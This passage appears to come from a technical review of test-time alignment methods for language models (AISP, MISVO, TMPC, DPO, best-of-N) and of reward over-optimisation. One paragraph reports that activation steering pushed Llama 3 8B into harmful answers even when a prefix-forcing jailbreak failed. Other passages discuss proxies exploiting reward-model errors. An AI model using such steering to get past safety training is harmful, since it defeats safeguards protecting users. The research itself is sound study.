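MBPP+ is a set of short programming problems. The reward was the share of a problem's unit tests that a program passed, so here the tests themselves guided AISP. The table gives the average share of tests passed on 120 problems:

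| Model | Best-of-N | AISP, λ = 0.1 | AISP, λ = 1 | MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 70.3% | 67.5% | 66.9% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 73.9% | 74.2% | 73.3% | 76.1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 73.3% | 70.8% | 70.0% | 73.3% |

AISP fell below best-of-N on two of the three models at both settings of λ. MISVO led on the two smaller models and tied with best-of-N on Llama. The paper reports that MISVO scored highest in six of seven settings across both tasks, but one of the six is this tie. The margins are small. Each problem is worth 0.83 percentage points, so MISVO's largest lead over best-of-N is about four problems, and its standard deviation between runs in that setting was 2.7 points.

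The same tests guided the search and graded the programs, so these figures measure how well each method finds a passing program when it can run those tests during the search. They don't predict how often it would write a correct program without the tests.

Identical scores probably explain part of AISP's shortfall on code. The first 16 programs may all pass the same share of the tests, or all fail every test if the problem is hard. MISVO's vectors then stay at zero and its next round draws 16 more ordinary samples, so it acts as best-of-N until some program scores differently from the rest. AISP's mean instead moves in a random direction, so its next programs come from an already perturbed model.

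### Measured drift

Entesari and colleagues measured how far the final vectors moved LFM2.5's token probabilities on 100 SHP prompts. They let the unsteered model write responses, computed the KL divergence between steered and unsteered probabilities at each token of that text, and added up the results. The table also includes versions of MISVO with other penalties:

| Method | Reward | Length of the steering vector | KL divergence (nats) |
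|---|---|---|---|
| MISVO | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 2,632 | 303.9 |
| No penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |
| KL penalty estimated directly | 8.49 | 459 | 120.1 |
| Penalty on length | 8.39 | 48 | 0.92 |
| Best-of-256 | 8.89 | – | – |

The steering vector here is the whole sequence of vectors, treated as one long vector. AISP drifted over six times as far as MISVO and earned a lower reward.

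With the Fisher penalty, MISVO's steering vectors were 28% shorter than without a penalty, and the divergence was 71% lower. If divergence grew with squared length, the shorter vectors alone would cut it by only about half, so the penalty also turned the steering away from the directions that disturb the probabilities most. The reward was 0.29 higher with the penalty.

The table is weaker evidence that a penalty on length is worse. That penalty kept the vectors so short that the model barely changed. If Entesari and colleagues kept λ at 1, as in their main runs, each update shrank the vectors by 10%, and a smaller λ might have given a better balance. The reward under this penalty is also puzzling, because a nearly unchanged model should do about as well as best-of-256 with the same number of samples, yet it scored 0.50 lower. Different sampling settings could explain the gap.

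MISVO is "minimally invasive" only compared with other steering methods. It diverges from the base model by 47.5 nats, while best-of-256 diverges by at most 4.5, by the formula in the first section. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because MISVO's uses text from the unsteered model and leaves out the choice of the best response. But 47.5 nats is also hard to reconcile with MISVO's own objective. With λ = 1, that much divergence should lower the objective by 47.5 units of reward, far more than steering can plausibly have added. Either the Fisher penalty badly underestimated the divergence, as it does for unlikely tokens, or 16 noisy updates left the vectors far from the objective's optimum.

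Another test suggests that the steering is too large for the theorem to apply. With 500 prompts and a single random seed, MISVO's reward was 9.26 with the fixed F̄. Recomputing the matrix on text from the steered model lowered this to 9.06, and also using the steered probabilities lowered it to 8.92. The three versions should be nearly equivalent for small vectors, but their rewards span 0.34, which is more than MISVO's lead over AISP on the same model. Estimating the KL penalty directly gave 8.35, perhaps because this includes the noisy effect on later text that MISVO leaves out. The most exact penalties therefore gave the lowest rewards, although they might do better with more samples per round.

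### How much of AISP's vector is noise

AISP's steering vector was nearly eight times as long as MISVO's. A rough estimate, which comes from neither paper, suggests that most of that length is accumulated noise.

LFM2.5 1.2B has pre-logits with 2,048 entries, according to the page for *hipfire-LFM2.5-1.2B*, a compressed copy of the model. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) lists the same size for its predecessor. A sequence of 512 positions therefore has 1,048,576 entries. Adding noise with a variance of 0.5 to each entry gives a noise vector with a typical length of √(1,048,576 × 0.5), or 724. If one rollout gets nearly all the weight in a round, the mean moves by about one such vector. Random vectors with a million entries are almost exactly perpendicular, so 16 of them add up to a length of 724 × √16, or about 2,900. AISP's weak pull back towards zero would shorten this by at most a percent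 or two.

Matching the measured length of 2,632 exactly requires an effective sample size of about 1.2 per round, which we would expect if λ was small for this reward model.

Selection by reward can explain very little of the length. If the reward rises steadily in one direction and doesn't depend on any other, the best of 16 Gaussian draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations along that direction, or 1.25 here. Sixteen rounds would add up to 20, less than 1% of 2,900.

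The drift measurements are consistent with this. Per unit of squared length, AISP's vector produced about a tenth of the divergence that MISVO's did. Random vectors mostly point in directions that have little effect on the likely tokens, whereas MISVO builds its vectors from the rows of W that make particular tokens more or less likely. The comparison is only suggestive, because the divergence isn't quadratic in vector length at these sizes.

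Noise can still do harm, and 303.9 nats is a large disturbance. Neither paper tries a simple change to AISP that might reduce it. Because AISP decodes greedily, we could set a rollout's control input to zero wherever it didn't change the chosen token, and the response would stay the same. Kanai and colleagues found that only about 10% of tokens changed in the early rounds, so this would remove most of the noise before it entered the mean.

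### AISP's falling average and its settings

On LFM2.5, the average reward of MISVO's responses rose from round to round, while AISP's fell in the later rounds. Entesari and colleagues consider the fall consistent with oversteering (pushing hidden states so far that the text gets worse), but they note that the average alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

Accumulated noise would produce such a fall. When one rollout gets all the weight, the new mean reproduces that rollout's response but suits only that exact text. Once fresh noise changes a token, the later vectors act on text AISP never selected them for, where they amount to large random shifts. After 16 rounds, the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8 per entry, four times that of the fresh noise. The best response so far can still improve during the fall.

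In Kanai and colleagues' own experiments, AISP's average rose except when λ was small. Those experiments used 32 rollouts per round instead of 16, responses of 128 tokens instead of 512, and a λ tuned to each reward model. More rollouts and a larger λ average out more noise, and shorter responses have fewer positions where noise can do harm.

The choice of λ therefore matters, but Entesari and colleagues don't state the value they used for AISP on SHP. They set σ² to 0.5 and α to 0.999, both within the range that Kanai and colleagues' tuning selected. The best λ varies widely between reward models, and a larger λ reduced the drift in Kanai and colleagues' measurements, so a better choice might have lowered AISP's 303.9 nats considerably. It is also unclear how Entesari and colleagues chose MISVO's settings, although they used a step size of 0.1 and a λ of 1 for all models and both tasks.

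On MBPP+, a program that passes every test gets about 22,000 times the weight of one that passes none when λ = 0.1, but only 2.7 times the weight when λ = 1, which AISP's correction term can outweigh. If most rounds are uninformative, the mean reaches a length of roughly 724 after 16 rounds, and the correction then varies between rollouts by about as much as the largest possible difference in reward. Yet the pass rates at the two settings differ by less than a percentage point on every model. This suggests that AISP's updates did little on these problems, and that its weaker results come partly from the kind of candidates it generates. Best-of-N with noise-perturbed candidates, a baseline Kanai and colleagues used, would have tested this, but the MISVO experiments omit it.

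### Time and memory

Equal numbers of samples don't mean equal cost. Entesari and colleagues timed ten SHP prompts on one Nvidia H200 processor, with 256 responses per prompt:

| Method | LFM2.5 1.2B: time | LFM2.5 1.2B: peak memory | Gemma 3 4B: time | Gemma 3 4B: peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-256 | 24.4 s | 3.7 GB | 79.1 s | 12.2 GB |
| AISP | 43.3 s | 3.5 GB | 195.7 s | 10.5 GB |
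| MISVO | 49.3 s | 10.7 GB | 167.1 s | 38.8 GB |

In the H200 test, AISP took about twice as long as best-of-N because best-of-N could process all 256 candidates together, while AISP had to work in 16 smaller batches. Kanai and colleagues measured an overhead of only 1%, but they compared one round of AISP with a best-of-N batch of the same size.

In the time MISVO takes, best-of-N could draw about 512 samples. If a prompt's rewards follow a bell curve, going from 256 to 512 samples raises the expected best reward by about 0.22 standard deviations. The standard deviation would have to be about 2.7 for this to make up MISVO's lead of 0.59 on LFM2.5. The paper doesn't report the standard deviation, so MISVO's advantage at equal time is plausible but untested.

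MISVO uses about three times as much memory as best-of-N, because it keeps hidden states from the first round and works with arrays as large as the vocabulary. Computing the Fisher products in pieces might reduce memory use, but Entesari and colleagues haven't tested it. They also haven't compared MISVO with fitting a small set of adapter weights to each prompt, which is another way to use the same reward at test time.

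### Hidden states that no prompt produces

One reason Entesari and colleagues give for their penalty is that steering may take a model into hidden states that never occur naturally. They cite *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026), which shares an author with the MISVO paper. A finite context window allows only finitely many prompts, so the hidden states that prompts can produce are isolated points in a continuous space. Mishra and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a steered state almost surely matches none of them. This holds for random steering vectors and for the common kind computed as a difference between average hidden states. Even if a vector is built to make the steered state match another prompt's state at one token, the two almost surely differ at the next.

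The experiments used three models with at most about a billion parameters. An algorithm that tries every token at each position recovered the original prompts from natural hidden states. With steered states, it found no match at the first token for any prompt or model. The nearest natural states usually belonged to the original prompt, which produced unsteered answers.

The theorem is a poor guide to how much steering is safe. It applies equally to a vector too small to change any token and to AISP's vector of length 2,632, because the steered states miss the isolated points in both cases. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of how close steered states come to natural ones for later work. Their proof also doesn't cover rounding in real hardware, although a test on a model with 4-bit weights gave similar results.

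The worry also applies less to AISP and MISVO than to the steering in those experiments, which adds a vector in the middle of the network, so later layers have to process the altered state. AISP and MISVO add a vector to the pre-logit, and it passes only through the final linear layer. The model then processes the chosen token as ordinary text, so every hidden state before the addition is one that some prompt could produce. The steering affects the output only through the token probabilities, which is a good reason to penalise changes in those probabilities rather than the vector's length.

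Mishra and colleagues conclude that, in safety tests, success at steering a model into harmful answers doesn't show that a prompt could do the same. They compared steering with an attack that forces the answer to begin with "Here". Against Llama 3 8B Instruct, the forced opening succeeded 93% of the time and steering 99%. Against a version trained to resist disturbances to its hidden states, the forced opening never succeeded, but steering still succeeded 91% of the time.

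## TMPC, which replans over stretches of text

Textual Model Predictive Control (TMPC) searches over text instead of hidden states. It collects the good passages from several drafts, puts them in the prompt and has the model write the whole response again. *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a version of MPPI for language. The work first appeared online in February 2025 under the name Plan2Align, and then at ICLR in 2026. TMPC needs only generated text and scores, so it would also work with a model whose hidden states the developer can't access.

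*Non-myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning* (2024) borrowed from model predictive control before TMPC did. It used look-ahead to choose a model's next action in reasoning and planning tasks, relying mainly on the model's own evaluation of where each action would lead.

### Horizon and dimension

Wang and colleagues argue that earlier methods make choices at the wrong scale. ARGS chooses one token at a time, so a 500-token response takes 500 choices, and it is hard to tell which of them made the result good or bad. They call this the curse of horizon. Methods that rewrite the whole response make only a few choices, but each is among an enormous number of possible texts, which they call the curse of dimensionality. TMPC instead works with segments of a few sentences.

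*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives some mathematical support for the second half of the argument. It studies a simplified reward that averages a separate score for each symbol. To beat the base model's average by ε, best-of-N over blocks of m symbols needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with mε². Suppose each of 100 tokens is independently good with probability one half, and the reward is the share of good tokens. Drawing two candidates at each position and keeping the better one gives 75 good tokens on average. Sampling complete responses instead produces one with 75 or more good tokens about once in 3.5 million draws.

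This example assumes that the method can accurately score each token as soon as it is generated. Reward models generally can't do this, which is one reason ARGS did so badly in the AISP experiments. Longer segments are easier to score accurately but harder to search, so the best length depends on the task and the reward model.

### One round on a short example

Wang and colleagues illustrate TMPC with three sentences from a Chinese novel:

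1. **Generate.** The model translates the whole passage. The second sentence comes out wrong. The Chinese says that the hero must have been confident of getting away unharmed, but the draft says that he had to resist as best he could.
2. **Pick out subgoals.** TMPC splits the draft into segments that match the source sentences and scores each one with a reward model. The first and third reach a threshold α and go into a buffer. The second does not.
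3. **Regenerate.** The model receives the source text together with the stored segments and translates the whole passage again. This time the second sentence is right.

The stored segments are the subgoals. TMPC finds them after the drafts are complete, so nobody has to divide the task into steps beforehand. A full run repeats the process three times with three new drafts each time. It varies the drafts by using different instructions, such as literal, formal or imaginative for translation. When the buffer is full, better segments replace worse ones. At the end, TMPC returns the complete draft with the highest reward.

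The buffer influences the next draft but doesn't determine it. Wang and colleagues say the new translation preserves the good segments, but only the first stayed the same. The third also reached the threshold, but the model reworded all of it.

TMPC is therefore a loose adaptation of MPPI. Text can't be averaged, so TMPC has no exponential weights and no λ. It keeps every segment that scores at least α, which is closer to the cross-entropy method that MPPI was compared with on the dirt track. Because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, α has to be set for each reward model. It was 1 for translation and 4 for long responses. In another of the paper's examples, a question about the first Renaissance fair, TMPC stored every segment of all three drafts, so the threshold had no effect.

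TMPC also follows the receding horizon only loosely. A car can't take back a command it has carried out, but TMPC starts again from the prompt in every iteration and can change any part of the response. Wang and colleagues describe the stored segments as "executed in hindsight", but TMPC could just as accurately be described as repeatedly optimising the whole response while keeping a memory of earlier segments.

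### Translation

All the experiments used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The translation experiment used passages of up to 1,024 tokens from Chinese literary texts and a reward model trained on rankings from MetricX-24, an automatic measure of translation quality. The final scores come from COMET, a different automatic measure, so the test is less circular than if the same model had been used for both guidance and scoring.

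TMPC generated ten translations per passage, and best-of-N generated 60. TPO, another baseline, turns the reward into written criticism and asks the model to revise. The table also includes a simple method in which the same model translates the passage and then rewrites each sentence separately.

| Method | Into English | Into Russian | Into German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unaltered | 84.4 | 86.3 | 89.0 |
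| RE-Control | 86.4 | 85.0 | 87.2 |
| Best-of-60 | 91.0 | 84.9 | 82.7 |
| TPO | 88.8 | 92.6 | 87.7 |
| Sentence-by-sentence rewriting | 92.7 | 90.4 | 91.0 |
| TMPC | 94.6 | 91.5 | 91.7 |
| GPT-4o, unaltered | 94.6 | 93.7 | 94.5 |

TMPC improved on the unaltered model in all three languages and matched the much larger GPT-4o in English. But sentence-by-sentence rewriting, which uses each sentence as a fixed subgoal instead of finding subgoals in hindsight, achieved 74% to 81% of that improvement. This leaves 0.7 to 1.9 points that we can credit to TMPC's planning.

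Most of the gain in English seems to come from fewer omissions. An alignment program couldn't match 10.5% of the sentences in the unaltered model's translations to the source, usually because the model had left something out or added something. TMPC reduced that share to zero. The scores are consistent with a measure that counts each unmatched sentence as zero. If so, the matched sentences average 94.2 for the unaltered model, 94.3 for best-of-60 and 94.6 for TMPC, which means TMPC made the translations more complete but hardly improved the matched sentences.

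Best-of-60 is a weak baseline here because it scored below the unaltered model in Russian and German. Either the reward model often preferred worse translations or the 60 samples came from a more random decoder.

TMPC's English translations improved for three iterations and then became slightly worse. TMPC keeps the draft with the highest reward so far, so more iterations can't lower the reward of the draft it returns. The decline in quality may therefore be mild over-optimisation, or it may be noise.

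### Long responses

For long responses, the team used the 1,024 test prompts from HH-RLHF with the longest preferred answers, and trained a reward model on 6,000 pairs from the same dataset. TMPC again generated ten responses. It beat best-of-20, which generates twice as many, and a DPO-trained version of the model in head-to-head comparisons judged by GPT-4. The comparison with RE-Control means little, because Wang and colleagues report that its value function didn't train well with their reward model on this dataset.

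The average reward rose from 4.36 after one iteration to 4.60 after three. By the Bradley–Terry formula, annotators should prefer the later response about 56% of the time. It is unclear how much of this rise comes from the subgoals, because TMPC chose from four responses after the first iteration and ten after the third. If the rewards for a prompt follow a bell curve, the best of ten independent responses is on average 0.51 standard deviations above the best of four. A standard deviation of only 0.46 would then explain the whole rise without subgoals.

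The ablations are better evidence that the buffer helps. When TMPC discarded the oldest segments instead of the worst, the reward dropped sharply, and limiting the buffer to one segment also lowered it. Other changes had smaller effects. Doubling the buffer size or the segment length lowered the reward by about 0.1, and using a less accurate reward model lowered it by 0.26.

TMPC took 108 seconds per response, compared with 8 seconds for the unaltered model, 40 for RE-Control and 363 for ARGS. TMPC can generate the three drafts within an iteration in parallel, but it has to run the iterations in sequence.

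### Programs

TMPC solved 61% of 500 short Python problems from MBPP, using five iterations with three programs in each. TPO solved 48%, and best-of-N also solved fewer than TMPC, even with up to 35 samples. As in the MISVO experiments, the reward was the share of unit tests passed, and the final score was based on the same tests.

This result doesn't support the argument about horizon and dimension, because a subgoal here is a complete program that passes at least one test, and the model rewrites the entire program each time. That is the kind of whole-response revision that Wang and colleagues criticise, with a buffer added. The prompt also includes the number of tests the stored program passed, which the model never receives in best-of-N.

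Passing some tests can also be a misleading sign of progress, because a function that answers yes or no will often pass a test by luck. One of the paper's examples asks for a function that checks whether a number is the difference of two squares. The first attempt checked whether the number was itself a square and passed one of three tests.

### The cost of committing early

Kanai and colleagues kept AISP's window fixed because responses lose diversity once their opening tokens are settled. They didn't test this by moving the window, and at least one experiment suggests otherwise. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) compared best-of-N with methods that choose among several candidates for each block of 16 tokens and never revise earlier blocks. On 1,024 prompts from Anthropic's dataset, the blockwise methods with four candidates per block earned a higher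 reward than best-of-16 over whole responses of 256 tokens, while generating about a quarter as many tokens. The reward was the lowest of several, since the aim was to satisfy all of them.

Those methods judged each block with a trained value function, which AISP doesn't have. Committing to a block early is much riskier with only a reward model meant for finished text. Drawing more candidates for the blocks that matter most, as *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) proposes, might also reduce the loss of diversity.

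TMPC avoids the problem in its original form because it never fixes a prefix. It can lose diversity in another way, since every new draft starts from the same stored passages. In the Renaissance fair example, all three drafts and the rewritten answer opened with the same sentence. Wang and colleagues found that a threshold of 5 reduced diversity and made TMPC behave more like best-of-N. Subgoals also don't guarantee that the new text is sound. The rewritten answer included a claim that the fair attracts thousands of visitors a year, which was in none of the drafts.

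### Which tasks suit each method

Neither paper compares AISP with TMPC, so when to use each is a judgement based on how they work. TMPC should do best on long outputs with parts that a reward model can score separately, such as translations and reports. It needs a model that follows rewriting instructions well and a context window large enough for the stored passages. It is also the clear choice when generating each response takes a lot of compute, because it generates ten responses compared with AISP's 1,024.

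AISP is better suited to short answers that only make sense as a whole, and to base models that can't reliably revise their own text. Its fixed window also helps when the opening determines the rest of the response, as when a model either refuses a request or begins to comply. AISP can try both openings up to the last round, whereas TMPC's later drafts will tend to follow whichever one scored well early on.

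### MPPI with a true receding horizon

No published study appears to have used MPPI on hidden states while committing to the first part of a response and replanning the rest. The closest work replans over actions written as text. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (Lu, Gao et al., 2026) describes an agent for simulated household and science tasks. At each step, a language model proposes up to eight actions, and a second component predicts the result of each. An evaluator assigns each prediction a cost between 0 and 100, and MPPI's formula, with λ = 10, converts the costs into weights. If there are only two actions, with costs of 10 and 40, their weights are 0.95 and 0.05. The language model is then shown the weights and chooses an action. The agent carries it out, observes the real result and plans again.

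Replanning has a clear purpose here, as it did for the racing car, because the environment may not respond as predicted. But the agent looks only one step ahead. It also can't average sentences, so the weights are only advice to the model that makes the choice.

With Google's Gemma 4 26B, the agent completed 65.7% of 134 household tasks, compared with 32.8% for the best baseline and 20.1% for ReAct, a standard agent that proposes one action at a time. The weighting explains little of this advantage, since the agent still completed 60.4% with a single candidate, which always has a weight of 1. With eight candidates and λ = 50, which makes the weights more equal, it completed only 53.7%. Much of the advantage must come from other parts of the system, such as its memory of earlier attempts, without which it completed 56.7%.

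*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) applies feedback control to hidden states. It measures the hidden state at each layer and adjusts the steering according to how far that state is from a target. The controller works from layer to layer, using a linear approximation of each one, and doesn't sample future text.

AISP could provide the missing experiment. It could commit 16 tokens at a time in a 128-token response, with four updates of 32 rollouts before each commitment. Every rollout would still run to the end, so the reward model would score only finished responses. The total would still be 32 updates, but the model would generate about 44% fewer tokens because the uncommitted part keeps shrinking. Comparing the rewards with those of the fixed window would show whether the loss of diversity outweighs the benefit of fitting later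 vectors to text that no longer changes.

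## Training the weights on the reward instead, with RLHF and DPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) change the model's weights to maximise the objective from the first section, expected reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the base model. After training, the model answers every prompt in a single pass without a reward model, whereas AISP must find new control inputs for each prompt.

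In RLHF, developers first train a reward model on annotators' choices. The language model then generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to make the better responses more likely. This repeats for many batches. Each response counts for

r(x, y) − λ log [ q(y | x) / p(y | x) ]

where q is the model in training and p is the base model. The average of this quantity over the model's own responses is the objective itself. The usual optimiser, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), follows a policy gradient, as MISVO does, but restrains how far each update moves the model. MISVO's gradient changes one vector per token position for one prompt, whereas RLHF's changes weights that all prompts share.

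### From the tilted distribution to DPO

DPO, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs neither a separate reward model nor newly generated responses. Its loss follows from the exact solution of the objective, the reward-tilted distribution:

q⋆(y | x) = p(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / η(x)

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ log [ q⋆(y | x) / p(y | x) ] + λ log η(x)

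The constant η(x) is intractable, but it is the same for every response to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so η(x) cancels:

P(annotator prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ( λ log [ q⋆(y₁ | x) / p(y₁ | x) ] − λ log [ q⋆(y₂ | x) / p(y₂ | x) ] )

Here σ(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−a)). DPO puts the model in training, q, in place of q⋆ and adjusts its weights to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. If they preferred y₁ to y₂, the loss for that pair is

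−log σ( λ log [ q(y₁ | x) / p(y₁ | x) ] − λ log [ q(y₂ | x) / p(y₂ | x) ] )

The three-token example confirms the algebra. With λ = 1, tilting raised B's probability from 0.245 to 0.592 and lowered A's from 0.665 to 0.359. The log-ratios of new to old probability are 0.88 for B and −0.62 for A. They differ by 1.5, which is how much B's reward exceeds A's.

Training starts with q equal to p, so every pair has a loss of 0.693. If the model then doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.223 with λ = 1 but only to 0.626 with λ = 0.1, so with the smaller λ the model has to move further from the base model to fit the same choice.

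With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, RLHF and DPO would reach the same solution. In practice, RLHF can correct mistakes in the model's new responses, while DPO learns only from the preference pairs it was given. RLHF can also use unit tests directly as a reward, but for DPO a developer would first have to turn the test results into pairs of better and worse programs.

### DPO against steering

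The AISP and MISVO papers include no trained baseline, so they can't show whether search beats training. The closest direct evidence comes from the Pref-CTRL paper, in which Ashrafi and colleagues compared DPO with steering by the gradient of a value function. They trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. They measured win rates against the human-preferred answers and used UltraRM to compute rewards.

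| Model and dataset | DPO's win rate: Llama / DeepSeek / GPT-5.1 | Lead over Pref-CTRL (points) | Reward: DPO / Pref-CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, SHP | 71.8% / 70.7% / 56.3% | −1.7 / +0.7 / +2.6 | −2.34 / −2.45 |
| Hermes, SHP | 83.5% / 79.1% / 65.8% | +3.1 / +2.7 / +4.4 | −2.15 / −2.17 |
| Vicuna, HH-RLHF | 85.1% / 89.0% / 81.2% | +2.2 / +3.4 / +6.6 | −5.59 / −5.29 |
| Hermes, HH-RLHF | 86.8% / 78.7% / 75.8% | +1.1 / −5.6 / +2.2 | −4.30 / −4.27 |

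DPO leads steering by 1.8 points on average. The lead varies by judge, from about 4 points with GPT-5.1 to 1.2 with Llama and 0.3 with DeepSeek. Training therefore has a modest advantage over steering on these datasets.

With Vicuna on HH-RLHF, all three judges gave DPO the higher win rate, but UltraRM scored Pref-CTRL's responses 0.30 higher than DPO's. Pref-CTRL's value function learned from UltraRM's scores, while DPO learned from the human choices in the dataset. Part of Pref-CTRL's reward may therefore come from exploiting UltraRM's errors. UltraRM may also give less weight to harmlessness than the annotators and the judges did.

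AISP and DPO both outscored RE-Control, but this shared baseline is a weak basis for comparing AISP with a trained model, because RE-Control hardly steered the model in the AISP experiments. Kanai and colleagues measured a divergence from the base model of only 0.172 nats for RE-Control, compared with 90.6 for AISP at one of its typical settings.

### The cost per prompt

At 7.75 seconds per round, AISP's 32 rounds take 248 seconds of A100 time for each prompt. If training an 8-billion-parameter model took 100 GPU-hours on the same hardware, AISP would use that much time after about 1,450 prompts. The 100 hours is an assumption, and the real figure depends on the amount of data, the method and whether the developer uses LoRA. AISP would match a 10-hour training run after about 145 prompts and a 1,000-hour run after about 14,500.

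Training is the better choice for a chat service, because AISP would take about 69,000 GPU-hours to answer a million prompts and each user would wait four minutes. For a single batch of a few hundred difficult prompts, AISP could take less compute than training. This comparison excludes the work of collecting preferences and training a reward model, which RLHF and AISP both require. DPO needs the preferences but not the reward model.

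AISP also doesn't have to use the same number of samples for every prompt. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, predict the result of best-of-N from a small number of samples by fitting a Gaussian to the highest scores and using it to estimate the expected maximum of a larger batch. If the fitted standard deviation is 0.5 for one prompt and 2 for another, doubling the samples from 512 to 1,024 adds about 0.1 to the first prompt's expected best score and 0.4 to the second's, so the extra samples should go to the second prompt.

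Li and colleagues also apply the prediction to partial responses. Their algorithm generates several openings, samples a few continuations of each, and uses the rest of the budget on the opening with the highest predicted maximum. AISP could similarly use an ordinary batch to decide which prompts to search fully, although the prediction is of the reward model's score, not real quality.

### When the reward changes

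Search becomes more attractive when there are many different rewards. If 1,000 users each have their own reward model, a separate 100 GPU-hour training run for each user would take 100,000 GPU-hours. Under the same assumptions as before, a user would need to send about 1,450 prompts before AISP used more compute than a personal training run. Search also lets a developer replace the reward model after release without retraining the language model.

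Search and RLHF both need only an evaluator's scores, so the reason to prefer search is that it can use a test written for the prompt at hand. Training on many programming problems makes a model better on average, but it can't guarantee that the next program works. If that program's tests are available when the model generates it, a search can run them and keep trying until the program passes.

Search can also be used after training. Entesari and colleagues tested MISVO on four models already tuned to follow instructions, and it still found responses with higher rewards than best-of-N did. Kanai and colleagues suggest combining AISP with fine-tuning in future work.

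Using the same reward twice has a cost, however. If training tilts the base distribution by exp(r/λ₁) and an ideal search then tilts the result by exp(r/λ₂), the combined temperature λ satisfies

1/λ = 1/λ₁ + 1/λ₂

In the three-token example, training with λ₁ = 1 gives B a probability of 0.592. A second tilt with λ₂ = 1 raises it to 0.867, the same probability that a single tilt with λ = 0.5 would give. The KL penalty in the second stage measures distance from the trained model, so it doesn't include how far training has already moved the model. A developer who chose λ₁ to limit over-optimisation may lose that protection by searching on the same reward model afterwards.

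### How quality falls as the score rises

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people to label pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised the proxy score and measured how the gold score changed.

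With both best-of-N and reinforcement learning, the gold score rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

Best-of-N: d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β). With illustrative values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.15, it peaks at 0.60 when N is about 148, then falls to 0.57 at N = 1,024 and 0.40 at N = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then confirmed that it held up to N = 60,000.

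One of their questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, a small proxy chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it chose a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it chose an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55. The decline is an average over many questions, and the gold score for a single question can rise or fall as the number of samples grows.

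Some of the shortfall comes from selecting on noise. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. On average, only half of any gain in the proxy score is then real. This effect alone can't make the gold score fall, because the gold score still rises on average as the proxy score rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

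Larger proxies and more training comparisons raised the gold score. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. In reinforcement learning, adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

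DPO omits the reward model but is still prone to over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods when GPT-4 win rates replace gold scores. A correction for answer length changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence but didn't prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

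### Why best-of-N gets worse with more samples

Suppose a reward model is right about every response except one in 1,000, which is worthless but gets the top score. Sampling more responses makes it more likely that one of these exceptions is drawn and selected. Best-of-16 returns a worthless response 1.6% of the time, best-of-64 6.2% and best-of-1,024 64%.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a general result. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's responses. Best-of-N can multiply the probability of any response by at most N, so the mean squared error on the responses it returns is at most Nε². If we leave out constants and logarithms, its shortfall in true reward compared with some better method is at most about

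C/N + √(Nε²)

Here C measures how rare the better method's responses are under the base model. If that method always gives the same response, and the base model produces it once in 1,000 attempts, C is 1,000. As N grows, the first term shrinks because the batch is more likely to contain a good response, while the second grows because the batch is also more likely to contain a bad response with a high score. Huang and colleagues construct cases where the true reward does fall in this way.

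Even with the best choice of N, the bound on best-of-N's shortfall shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), where ε is the reward model's error. Reducing that error by a factor of eight improves the bound by a factor of four, compared with a factor of eight for the best possible method. The best N is also hard to find in practice because it can differ from prompt to prompt.

Their remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the KL divergence in the objective with the chi-squared divergence:

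χ²(q ‖ p) = ½ E_p[(q/p − 1)²]

Squaring the ratio makes it very expensive to raise the probability of a rare response by a large factor. This is useful because the reward model's expected error under q is at most ε√(1 + 2χ²), so limiting the divergence limits the damage from errors. The solution gives each response a weight that rises linearly with its score instead of exponentially:

q(y | x) = p(y | x) × max(0, (r(x, y) − c)/β)

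The constant β sets the strength of the penalty, and c is a cut-off that makes the probabilities add up to one. The algorithm estimates c from N responses. It then draws new responses and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, stopping when it accepts one or reaches its limit.

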